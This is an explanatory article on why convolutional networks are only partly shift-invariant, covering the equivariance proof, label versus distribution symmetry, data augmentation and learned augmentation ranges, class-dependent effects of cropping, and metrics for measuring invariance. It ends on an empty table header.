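# Why convolutional networks are only partly invariant, and how data augmentation and test-time averaging help

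## What convolution guarantees and what it leaves out

A convolutional neural network is a trainable program for images and other data that lie on a grid. It slides small filters over the image, passes their responses through further layers of the same kind, and outputs a label such as "cat" or "tumour". An idealised convolutional network is translation-invariant, meaning that it gives an object the same label wherever the object appears in the frame. The networks in use are only roughly invariant, although people often describe them as translation-invariant too.

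Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved the object in a photograph sideways by one pixel, too little for a viewer to notice, and the score that the network InceptionResNetV2 gave the correct class fell abruptly. They then tested one-pixel shifts on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images used as a standard test. The top prediction of ResNet-50, a widely used network, changed in about 6% of cases when they moved a crop window, and in about 20% when they moved a shrunken copy of the photograph on a black background. For the worst combinations of network and set-up, the rate was close to 30%. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop window in the same way and included ConvNeXt-L, a larger and more recent convolutional network. Its predicted class still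 changed after about 2% of one-pixel shifts, compared with 5.5% for ResNet-50.

### Transformations, groups and orbits

A *label-preserving transformation* is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same. A cat stays a cat when it moves to the left of the frame. A microscope slide has no right way up, so rotating a tissue image by 90 degrees doesn't change the diagnosis. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* defines a symmetry of a learning problem as a label-preserving transformation that can also be undone.

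A *symmetry group* is a set of such transformations that contains "do nothing", the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. A square has eight symmetries, which form a group: rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and reflections across the vertical axis, the horizontal axis and the two diagonals. Any two in succession amount to one of the eight; for instance, a quarter turn followed by a left-right flip is a reflection across a diagonal. The 270-degree turn undoes the 90-degree turn, and each reflection undoes itself. "Do nothing" and the quarter turn alone would not form a group, because two quarter turns make a half turn, which is not in that set. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) combines these rotations and reflections with shifts for use on microscope slides. Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional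 Networks* that whole-pixel shifts also form a group, since two shifts add up to a third and the opposite shift undoes each one.

The *orbit* of an input is the set of all versions of it that a symmetry group can produce. Under the symmetries of the square, a tissue image has an orbit of up to eight images, while a uniformly grey image has an orbit of one.

A network f is *invariant* to a transformation g if transforming its input x leaves the output unchanged, so that f(gx) = f(x). It is *equivariant* if the output transforms in a matching way, so that f(gx) = g f(x). Naming the object in a photograph calls for invariance, while marking its pixels calls for equivariance, since the marked region should move with the object.

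A classifier also needs its inner layers to be equivariant because, as Cohen and Welling argue, invariant features carry no information about how they are arranged. Once a layer discards position, later layers can't detect whether two eyes and a mouth are arranged as they are in a face.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) distinguishes hard restrictions, which rule functions out, from soft preferences, which favour some functions without ruling any out. The convolutional network is Wilson's standard example of a hard restriction. A network in which every unit has its own connection to every pixel becomes convolutional when each unit keeps only its connections to a small neighbourhood and the units use the same weights at every position.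 The resulting network has far fewer weights to learn, and each of its layers has to treat all positions alike.

### The parts of a convolutional classifier

A *filter* is a small array of weights, often 3 × 3. A convolutional layer places it over one position of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath, adds up the products, and repeats this with the same weights at the next position. The results form a *feature map*, a grid that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. (This operation is technically cross-correlation. As the chapter *Group Convolution on Homogeneous Spaces* notes, deep learning calls it "convolution", and the difference doesn't matter for shifts.) A layer usually has many filters, each producing its own feature map, and the filters of the next layer take all of these maps as input.

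After filtering, the network applies a *pointwise nonlinearity*, a function that acts on each value separately. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single convolution.

*Stride* is the step between the positions where a layer keeps its output. A stride of 2 keeps every second position in each direction. This subsampling leaves a quarter of the values, so later layers need less computation. *Padding* is a border of values, usually zeros, that lets a filter operate at the edge of the image. *Pooling* summarises each small window of a feature map by its average or maximum, and in most networks it has a stride of 2 or more.

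The final part of the network turns feature maps into a score for each class. Older designs such as VGG-16 flatten the maps into one long list and give every entry its own weights. ResNet-50 and many other later networks use *global average pooling*, which replaces each feature map with its mean over all positions, and then pass only these means to a linear classifier.

### The proof

Let x be a one-dimensional signal with N positions, and let w be a filter. With a stride of 1, the output at position n is y[n] = Σₖ w[k] x[n + k]. To avoid edge effects, we arrange the positions in a ring, as in the chapter *Grids*, so values that leave at one end re-enter at the other. A translation on this ring is called a *circular shift*. Shifting the signal by t whole positions gives x′[n] = x[n − t], and we write y′ for the output computed from x′.

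y′[n] = Σₖ w[k] x′[n + k] = Σₖ w[k] x[n + k − t] = y[n − t]

mean of y′ = (1/N) Σₙ y[n − t] = (1/N) Σₙ y[n] = mean of y

Convolution is equivariant to shifts, meaning that shifting and then convolving gives the same result as convolving and then shifting (first line). Global average pooling then makes the result invariant (second line), because the mean adds up the same numbers from a different starting point. The same holds for images, with two indices instead of one.

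The pointwise nonlinearity also commutes with shifts, because it applies the same function at every position. Any stack of convolutions and pointwise nonlinearities therefore commutes with shifts too. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, state the general rule that an equivariant feature extractor followed by an invariant classifier is invariant as a whole.

In a small example, the filter multiplies the left neighbour by 1, the position itself by 2 and the right neighbour by −1. The signal has eight positions on a ring and is shifted one place to the right.

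| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Filter output | 0 | −1 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Shifted signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Filter output | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

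At position 3, for instance, the original signal gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 7. After the shift the same 7 appears at position 4, and the mean stays at 1.25.

Azulay and Weiss stress that convolution guarantees shift equivariance for every pattern, including patterns unlike anything in the training set, whereas a network that has learned to ignore shifts may do so only for familiar images. Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, gives the converse theorem that a linear layer that commutes with every shift must be a convolution. Shift equivariance in linear layers therefore requires sharing weights across positions.

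### The neocognitron

The belief that real networks have this property is older than modern networks. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a layered network that was modelled on the visual system and inspired later convolutional designs. Its "S-cells" detect features, and all the S-cells in one plane have the same input connections, shifted from cell to cell. Each "C-cell" takes input from a small group of S-cells and responds when at least one of them is active, so a small movement of the pattern has little effect on its response. Fukushima stacked three such pairs of layers and wrote that the response of the last layer is "not affected by the pattern's position at all".

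Fukushima supported this sentence with a computer simulation. He showed the network the digits 0 to 4 on a grid of 16 × 16 cells, 20 times each and at random positions. Each digit came to activate only one cell of the last layer, wherever it appeared on the grid. A version with all ten digits also worked, but only with careful tuning. These were good results for 1980, but they concern a handful of simple shapes on 256 cells. The proof does not cover the neocognitron, which subsamples as later networks do. Its planes shrink from 16 × 16 cells to 10 × 10, 8 × 8, 6 × 6, 2 × 2 and finally a single cell. Elsewhere in the same paper, Fukushima wrote more cautiously that position affects the response "little". Azulay and Weiss quote the stronger wording when they explain why people expect convolutional networks to be invariant.

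### What the proof needs

The two-line argument depends on five conditions.

- *No subsampling.* Every layer has to keep its output at every position. With a stride of 2, a one-pixel shift of the input would have to become a half-position shift of the output, and the output grid has no half positions. The distortion that can follow is called aliasing.

- *No edges.* On a ring nothing gets lost. On an ordinary line, a shift of five places would push the 3 in the example off the end, and with zeros as padding the mean would fall from 1.25 to 0.25. Photographs behave like the line. When a camera turns slightly, as Shifman and Weiss point out, a strip of the scene leaves the frame on one side and a new strip enters on the other. Padding can also give away where the edge is.

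- *Whole-pixel shifts.* The t in the proof is an integer. Michaeli and colleagues observe that a continuously moving camera rarely shifts the image by a whole number of pixels. A *fractional shift*, which software computes by interpolation, produces new pixel values and not just old values in new places. Exact invariance to whole-pixel shifts does not carry over. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested a small network whose predictions never changed under circular whole-pixel shifts, and half-pixel shifts still changed 12.5% of them.

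- *A position-free final layer.* Averaging removes position; flattening keeps it. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, compared the two endings on VGG-16 with 160 classes. The flattened version had 5,243,040 trainable weights and the averaged one 82,080. The ratio is almost exactly 64, which fits a final map of 8 × 8 positions with separate weights for each. Averaging cut the mean relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining sensitivity rose and fell periodically with the size of the shift, and the team attributes it to the pooling layers, which still subsample.

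- *Translation as the only symmetry.* The proof covers shifts and no other transformation. Mirror the signal in the example, so that it reads 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, and the same filter gives a mean of 1.375 where it gave 1.25 before. Rotation fails in the same way. Cohen and Welling show that turning the image has the same effect on a feature map as turning the filter the opposite way and then turning the map, so an ordinary network would need rotated copies of its filters to keep up.

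Most networks in use fail several of these conditions. ResNet-50 meets the fourth because it averages its last feature maps, but it subsamples repeatedly and pads with zeros, and the shifts in its input photographs are neither circular nor whole-pixel. The original VGG-16 fails the fourth condition as well. On tissue slides, where rotations and reflections also preserve the label, both networks fail the fifth too.

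The restriction is thus less strict in practice than in theory. Wilson reports that, as a result, vision transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another and have no built-in shift equivariance, can become more translation-equivariant through training than convolutional networks are. Michaeli and Soudry, however, describe transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than convolutional networks. Measurements by Shifman and Weiss suggest that each claim holds for some models. They used each network's internal representation to look up the most similar image in a set of 1,300, and checked whether a one-pixel shift changed the result. The result stayed the same 71% of the time for a plain vision transformer, 76% for ResNet-50, and 85% for DINOv2, a transformer trained at a much larger scale.

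## Deciding which transformations preserve the label

Every way of making a network invariant starts from a list of transformations that should not change its output. Redesigned layers build the list into the network. *Data augmentation* trains the network on transformed copies of the examples, with their labels unchanged. *Test-time averaging* runs a trained network on several transformed copies of an input and averages the predictions. All three depend on the list being right. If the list includes a transformation that changes the correct label, an exactly invariant network gives the original and transformed inputs the same label, so it must get at least one wrong.

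### Label symmetry and distribution symmetry

A transformation g can satisfy either of two symmetries without satisfying the other. *Label symmetry* means that g preserves the label, so p(y | gx) = p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct label for x. *Distribution symmetry* means that the original and transformed versions are equally common in the data, so p(gx) = p(x).

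*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of coffee mugs, which tend to appear in photographs with the handle at the side. A mug in any other position is still a mug, so mugs have label symmetry but not distribution symmetry. Baseballs have both, because they appear in every orientation.

*Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of the opposite case, a data set showing two video-game characters, Mario and Iggy. Each character is upright or upside down, then tilted by up to 45 degrees. The label records both the character and which way up it is. If the two positions are equally common, a half turn leaves the distribution of images unchanged but changes every label.

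Invariance is correct whenever label symmetry holds, but distribution symmetry affects how much invariance helps. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) illustrates this with images of rectangles whose sides are parallel to the frame. Augmenting the data with rotations adds rectangles at all other angles, so the network has to learn about inputs that the original data never contained.

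### Common cases

In a typeface where the 9 is an upside-down 6, a half turn changes the label. Handwriting is less clear-cut. Lawrence and colleagues treat handwritten 6s and 9s as similar but distinct shapes, and their results support this. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network still reached 97.6% accuracy when every digit was rotated by a random multiple of a quarter turn. Orientation helps identify these digits, but their strokes also differ.

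Whether a transformation preserves an image's label can depend on the task. Mirroring a photo of a cat in front of a shop sign doesn't change whether the photo contains a cat, so a cat detector can be invariant to reflection. But mirroring turns "b" into "d" and "p" into "q", so a network trained to read the sign must not be.

Mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the right side of the body, a rare condition that a radiologist would report. It also swaps the left and right lungs. Reflections are therefore unsafe if the label names a side or depends on the layout of the organs. Tissue slides have no such layout, so all eight rotations and reflections of a square are safe, as they are for positions in the board game Go.

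Training pipelines for photographs usually cut out a random part of the image and enlarge it, which assumes that the part still shows the object. Miao, Rainforth and colleagues point out in *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2023) that almost any piece of a picture of grass shows grass, while many pieces of a picture of cattle show no cattle. Colour changes can also make the label wrong. A yellow leaf turned green is still a leaf, but a lemon turned green looks like a lime.

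### Why a limited range is not a group

A common compromise is to allow only small rotations, say up to 15 degrees either way. These rotations do not form a symmetry group, because two rotations of 10 degrees make one of 20, which exceeds the limit.

Even a limited range of rotations cannot preserve the label of every possible image. If a 15-degree turn never changed any label, twelve in succession would not either, and a printed 6 would have the same label as a 9. The range is safe only for images that start close to their usual orientation. A 6 that already lies on its side needs a smaller turn to become a 9 than an upright 6 does.

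Averaging over a limited range also fails to give exact invariance. Averaging over a full group G does give it, as Rommel, Moreau and Gramfort (2022) prove in *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers*. Let f̄(x) be the average of f(gx) over all g in G. If x is first transformed by some u in G, the average is over f(gux). As g runs through the group, gu runs through the same group in a different order, so the average is the same. With rotations limited to 15 degrees either way, the average for x covers angles from −15 to 15, while the average for x turned by 15 degrees covers angles from 0 to 30. Benton and colleagues make the same calculation for a range of 90 degrees either way. They add that a network that has learned to classify all the rotated training images correctly will still be nearly invariant within that range. *Data Augmentation* (2026) proves that a sufficiently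 flexible model needs the average over the entire group to be exactly invariant.

### Testing a data set for symmetry

Someone who knows the task has to decide whether a transformation preserves the label. Distribution symmetry, by contrast, can be measured without labels, using a test by Lawrence and colleagues. The test splits the data in half and applies a random transformation from the group to each item in one half. A small network then learns to tell the two halves apart, and its accuracy on held-out items is m. If the data are symmetric, the halves look alike and m is about 50%.

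The upper limit depends on the group. Suppose that a group has r members and that the r versions of an object occur with frequencies θ₁ to θᵣ. The best possible accuracy is then

m = 1 − ½ Σᵢ min(1/r, θᵢ)

If only one version ever occurs, this gives a limit of 1 − 1/(2r), because the classifier can recognise every transformed item except those that happened to receive the "do nothing" transformation. For the four quarter turns the limit is 87.5%. The classifier scored 86.9% on MNIST, so the digits are almost perfectly aligned. An earlier test by Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023) measures the distance between the two halves with a kernel, a similarity function that the user has to choose. Lawrence and colleagues object that a suitable kernel is hard to find for data such as molecules, and the resulting distance is hard to interpret.

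They then trained networks with and without rotations and tested them on both original and rotated data. Besides MNIST, they used ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 three-dimensional computer models in 40 categories, and QM7b, a set of 7,211 small molecules. The QM7b figures are errors, so lower is better. They measure how well the networks predicted a molecule's dipole moment, an arrow that describes how charge is distributed.

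| Data set | m | Nothing rotated | Only training data rotated | Only test data rotated | Both rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (accuracy) | 86.9% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 40.7% | 97.6% |
| ModelNet40 (accuracy) | 93.9% | 78.1% | 62.0% | 16.9% | 62.4% |
| QM7b (error) | 89.7% | 100 | 52 | 161 | 53 |

Augmentation lowered accuracy on ModelNet40 by 16 percentage points, although rotating an object does not change its label. The network trained without augmentation had relied on the objects' alignment, and it failed almost completely when the test objects were rotated. Which network is better therefore depends on whether the objects it is used on will be aligned in the same way.

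QM7b is strongly aligned too, yet augmentation nearly halved the error on unrotated test molecules. A high m is therefore not enough to predict that augmentation will do harm. Lawrence and colleagues propose a second number, t, which measures whether orientation carries information about the label. They use an untrained equivariant network to assign an orientation to each object, and a second model to predict the label from that orientation alone. They then repeat this with randomly rotated objects and take the ratio of the two results. A t of 1 means orientation doesn't help predict the label.

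On ModelNet40, predicting from orientation alone gave 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, so t was 1.41. For the dipole moments in QM7b, t was 1.03. When the team turned every molecule so that its dipole pointed along the same axis, t rose to 3.54, and an ordinary network without augmentation beat an equivariant one. The team recommends reading m and t together, but has not established a value of t above which augmentation does harm.

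Their analysis of linear regression suggests how augmentation can raise the error. A feature that depends on orientation may be strongly correlated with an invariant feature that determines the answer. Augmentation makes the first feature useless, so the model has less information to predict from. In their linear model, this can raise the error when there are more features than examples, which is typical of neural networks. With fewer features than examples and no penalty on the weights, augmentation always helped.

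### Harm to particular classes

A transformation can also preserve the label for most classes and change it for a few. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random crops and varied the smallest share of the image that a crop could keep, from 100% down to 8%. Average accuracy rose as this minimum fell, but accuracy on "barn spider" dropped from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. In a statistical test at the 95% level, cropping failed to help 4.5% of the 1,000 classes with ResNet-50, compared with 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for a small ConvNeXt.

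One study tested six trained networks on cropped images to find where cropping stops preserving the label. Averaged over all classes, accuracy began to fall when less than about 30% of the image remained. The networks could still recognise some classes at 8%, but accuracy on others began to fall at about 50%. A single crop setting for all classes is therefore too strong for some of them. This matters because, as the paper proves, a network that fits every augmented example perfectly, including those whose true label has changed, must differ from the correct function.

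However, changed labels cannot be the whole explanation, because Balestriero and colleagues found similar effects with weight decay, which penalizes large weights and doesn't alter the images. By the same statistical test, weight decay failed to help 30.3% of classes in ResNet-50.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, replied that much of the damage comes from ImageNet's labels. Each photograph has one official label, even if several would be right. For example, "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes. The team rescored the networks using labels from human annotators who had listed every acceptable answer. The average accuracy loss in the 50 worst-affected classes fell from 5 percentage points to 1, and for "barn spider", the strongest cropping now gave the best accuracy. Some real harm remained, with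 37 classes still losing between 4 and 11 points.

They also classified the confusions behind the largest losses. About 53% were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Another 16% were between classes with practically the same meaning. The remaining 10% involved unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

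This analysis explains why the classes harmed by cropping did not recover when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping them. Kirichenko and colleagues trace the harm to cropping the other class in each pair. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but still carry the label "car", so the network learns to classify wheels as cars. Protecting the "wheel" class therefore requires cropping cars less. Kirichenko and colleagues applied this by reducing cropping for the 50 classes that had gained the most false positives, images of other classes that the network wrongly assigned to them.

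| Cropping in training | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (crops keep at least 8%) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class (at least 60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Reduced for the 50 classes with the most new false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The last policy recovers almost half of the accuracy gain that mild cropping would give the harmed classes, and it lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points. Finding out which classes to adjust requires several training runs at different augmentation strengths.

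Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, argue that unequal accuracy across classes is a general result of training for the best average. In their experiments, cropping widened the gap between the best and worst classes by 0.5 to 1 point on four smaller data sets and narrowed it by 3 points on ImageNet. The earlier findings can still hold, because particular classes can lose accuracy even when the overall gap shrinks. The paper's remedy, CLAM, gives more weight to low-scoring classes after each pass through the training data, within a fixed limit. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it raised accuracy on the worst tenth of classes from 53.6% to 56.4%. On ImageNet the gain was 0.8 points, well within the reported spread of more than 2 points.

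### Learning the range from data

Instead of choosing a range by hand, one can let training find it. Augerino, the method of Benton and colleagues, treats the width of the range as one more number to learn. For rotations up to an angle θ, with f_w a network with weights w, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random number ε between −1 and 1 and turn the image x by the angle εθ. Because the angle is a multiple of θ, gradient descent can work out how a small change in θ would affect the loss.
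2. Classify the turned image and compute the usual loss ℓ against the original label y.
3. Subtract λθ², a reward for a wide range, where λ is a small constant.
4. Adjust w and θ together to reduce the total.
5. At test time, average the predictions over several angles from the learned range.

With T(φ) for a rotation by φ, the objective is

L(w, θ) = E[ℓ(f_w(T(εθ)x), y)] − λθ²

where E is the average over ε. The full version learns six widths at once, for horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, two directions of scaling, and shear.

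The reward is necessary because a wider range never makes the training images easier to fit. Without it, the range shrinks to zero, as Rommel and colleagues confirmed in their own version. A small reward is enough, since the loss stays almost flat while the rotations preserve the labels and climbs steeply once they start to mix up classes. On the Mario and Iggy images, θ settled near the correct 45 degrees whether it started too wide or too narrow. When the task was to report the angle of a rotated face, the range shrank to 0.003 radians, or about 0.2 degrees. But the method can detect only conflicts that occur in the training set. If a set of printed digits contained no 9s, nothing would stop the range for 6s from growing to a full circle.

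With four transformed copies of each image in training, Augerino reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 92.6% with a standard fixed set of augmentations and 90.6% with none. With only one copy, Augerino reached 92.2%, slightly below the fixed set.

Augerino adjusts the widths of transformations from a given list of candidates. AugNet, by Rommel and colleagues, also learns which candidates to use, giving each one a weight as well as a strength. Augerino's reward doesn't work here, because training can put all the weight on a transformation of strength zero and still increase the reward by strengthening the unused ones. AugNet therefore rewards the product of weight and strength. On Mario and Iggy, it selected rotation from five candidates and found the correct angle.

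Both methods learn one range for all images, although a lemon can change colour less than a leaf before its label becomes wrong. InstaAug, by Miao and colleagues, adds a small network that computes a separate range for each image, and its training rewards variety averaged over all images. With crops on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, InstaAug reached 66.0% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for carefully tuned random crops and 63.2% for a variant of InstaAug with one shared range. Augerino converged to crops that hardly varied and scored 55.0%, no better than training without augmentation. For a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, averaging over ten of InstaAug's learned crops raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.2%, while averaging over ten random crops lowered it to 79.6%. *Adaptive Canonicalization* uses no range. For each input, it selects the single version that scores best on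 a chosen criterion and runs the network on that version.

*LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) doesn't need a list of candidate transformations. It learns continuous transformations as small matrices and can apply each one by any amount. Its training objective combines the loss on the original images, the loss on transformed copies, and penalties for transformations that barely change the image or resemble one another. On digits rotated through the full circle, it reached 99.1% accuracy, the same as augmentation with the known rotations.

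In a harder test, the training digits were rotated up to 90 degrees from upright and the test digits were rotated further. LieAugmenter averaged 90.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, compared with 55.2% for training without augmentation. Augmentation with the known rotations scored 99.1%, although Santos-Escriche and colleagues describe LieAugmenter as matching it. On synthetic data without any continuous symmetry, the method found a different transformation in each run, so users can take such disagreement as a warning that the symmetry may not be real. The method cannot discover reflections, because the gradual transformations it learns cannot turn an image into its mirror image.

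## Measuring how invariant a trained network is

One can test whether a trained network is invariant to a transformation by applying it to held-out images and comparing the outputs. The score depends heavily on how the test is done. On the same 1,000 photographs, Shifman and Weiss obtained scores for ResNet-50 ranging from 94.5% to 10.4%, depending on the size of the shift, whether they averaged over shifts or searched for the worst one, and whether they compared predicted classes or internal features.

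### Comparing predictions

Let c(x) be the class that a network predicts for image x, and let T_s shift an image by s. *Consistency* is the share of predictions that survive a random shift:

consistency = P[c(T_s x) = c(x)]

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) compares two randomly shifted copies of an image with each other, while Shifman and Weiss compare one shifted copy with the original. Azulay and Weiss report the probability that the top prediction changes, which is 1 minus consistency.

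Consistency does not measure whether predictions are correct. A network that labels every image "cat" is 100% consistent. High accuracy also guarantees high consistency. If a network's accuracy is a both before and after the shift, at least a fraction 2a − 1 of its predictions must stay the same. At 98% accuracy, consistency cannot fall below 96%, so it is best to compare networks of similar accuracy.

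*Generalization to translation shifts* (Gunasekar, 2022) instead measures accuracy on the shifted images, P[c(T_s x) = y], where y is the correct label. This gives less weight to images that the network gets wrong anyway. But accuracy doesn't change when a prediction moves from one wrong class to another, and newly correct predictions can cancel out newly wrong ones.

*Mean absolute change* (MAC) uses the probability that the network assigns to its original top class, k = c(x):

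MAC = E|p_k(T_s x) − p_k(x)|

The predicted class can flip when two classes are almost tied, even though the probabilities have barely moved. It can also stay the same while the top probability falls from 95% to 55%. MAC distinguishes these cases, but it depends on how confident the network is, so rescaling the scores before they become probabilities changes MAC without changing any predicted class.

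A *worst-case* measure counts an image as stable only if every shift in a chosen set S leaves its class unchanged:

worst-case robustness = E[min over s in S of 1{c(T_s x) = c(x)}]

Here 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If exactly one of 20 shifts changed the prediction for each image, consistency would be 95% and worst-case robustness would be 0%. Michaeli and Soudry use a stricter version, worst-case accuracy, which requires the correct class at every shift.

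These measures use only the classifier's final answer. That answer can stay the same while the internal features change, which matters if another program uses those features. To detect such changes, Shifman and Weiss find the image most similar to each image among others of the same class, as in the first section. The table shows the share of images for which the predicted class or the most similar image stayed the same.

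| Network | Accuracy | Class, random 1-pixel shift | Class, worst 1-pixel shift | Class, worst shift up to 9 pixels | Nearest image, random 1-pixel shift | Nearest image, worst 1-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| Plain vision transformer | 76.3% | – | – | – | 71.0% | 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
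| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 62.4% |

For DINOv2, a random one-pixel shift changes the predicted class about 2% of the time, but for 38% of images, at least one such shift changes which image is nearest. The nearest-image test is strict because two almost equally similar candidates can swap places after a tiny change in the features.

Models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) tested them with small shifts, rescaled images and reworded questions. A substantial fraction of the answers changed under at least one of these. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, leading models at the time, often failed after shifts of a few pixels.

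### The one-pixel experiment

Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They changed each image by one pixel in four ways:

- *Crop:* cut a random square out of the photograph, resize it to the network's input size, and move the square one pixel diagonally.
- *Black frame:* shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random on a black background, and move it by one pixel.
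- *Filled frame:* do the same, but fill the background with colours blended from nearby pixels.
- *Rescaling:* leave the small photograph in place on black and enlarge it by one pixel, for instance from 100 × 100 to 101 × 101.

They took three of the networks from the software library PyTorch and three from Keras. For two of the four tests, they published a direct comparison:

| Network | Top prediction changed, crop | Top prediction changed, black frame | MAC, crop | MAC, black frame |
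|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| DenseNet-121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |
| VGG-16, Keras | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |

The flips were not all near-ties, because a MAC of 0.086 means that the probability of the top class moved by almost 9 percentage points on average. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ by a factor of two on crops, so a score for one trained network doesn't necessarily hold for others with the same design.

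Gunasekar objects to the tests that place a small picture in a black frame, because the networks were trained on ordinary photographs and the framed pictures differ from these in more than position. Azulay and Weiss's own results partly support this objection. When the embedded picture was about 220 pixels wide, close to the networks' expected input size, one-pixel changes altered about 10% of predictions, compared with about 30% at 100 pixels for the more modern networks. Azulay and Weiss take this as evidence that networks learn invariance mainly for images that resemble their training data. Under either interpretation, the 6 to 7% for PyTorch networks is the better estimate for ordinary photographs, and the higher figures apply to small objects in unusual surroundings.

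### Circular shifts and shifted crops

Shifting an image leaves a gap at its edge. A circular shift fills the gap with the pixels pushed off the opposite edge, while a shifted crop fills it with new pixels from a larger photograph.

Suppose a network outputs only the mean of its input. The larger photograph is the row 5, 0, 1, 3, 0, 2, and the network receives the middle four values, 0, 1, 3, 0, whose mean is 1. A circular shift one place to the right gives 0, 0, 1, 3. The mean is still 1, as it would be after any circular shift, because the values are only reordered. Moving the crop one place to the left shifts the contents by the same amount but brings in a new value, giving 5, 0, 1, 3, with a mean of 2.25. The network therefore passes every circular test but fails this one.

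On CIFAR-10, Zhang uses circular shifts and convolutions that wrap around the edges in the same way, so any remaining error must come from the network's layers. On ImageNet, he uses shifted crops, which are closer to how people normally train and test such networks. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, point out that crops can lower measured consistency even in a network without subsampling.

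Shifman and Weiss measured the difference between circular and crop shifts on a convolutional network that Michaeli and colleagues had designed to be exactly invariant to circular shifts. The worst one-pixel crop shift still changed the predicted class for 2.7% of images and the nearest image for about 10%. A perfect score on circular shifts therefore doesn't guarantee that the output will stay the same when the camera moves. Circular shifts also put a visible seam through most photographs, so a poor score may be partly due to the seam.

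Crops also limit how far an image can be shifted. A 224 × 224 pixel crop of a 256 × 256 image can move only 16 pixels in each direction from the centre, and large movements may push the object out of view. Shifman and Weiss therefore used only photographs in which every possible crop contained the object. Gunasekar instead added a border of average colour to all training and test images, which let her shift the contents by up to 8 of the original pixels in each direction without losing any of the image.

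### What whole-pixel tests miss

A fractional shift creates new pixel values, so it can change the output of a network that handles whole-pixel shifts perfectly. Take a network that applies ReLU and then averages. Its input is a smooth wave that repeats every four pixels, on a ring with four positions:

| Shift | Input | After ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
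| 1 pixel | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| ½ pixel | 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 0.35 |

Every row contains the same wave, sampled at different points. A test that used only whole-pixel shifts would show perfect invariance, but a half-pixel shift raises the output by 41%.

Michaeli and Soudry tested both kinds of shift on XCiT, a vision transformer that mixes feature channels instead of comparing patches directly. The table gives the consistency of the unmodified networks under circular shifts, in order of accuracy. For the three smaller data sets, they fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet.

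| Data set and network size | Accuracy | Whole-pixel consistency | Half-pixel consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
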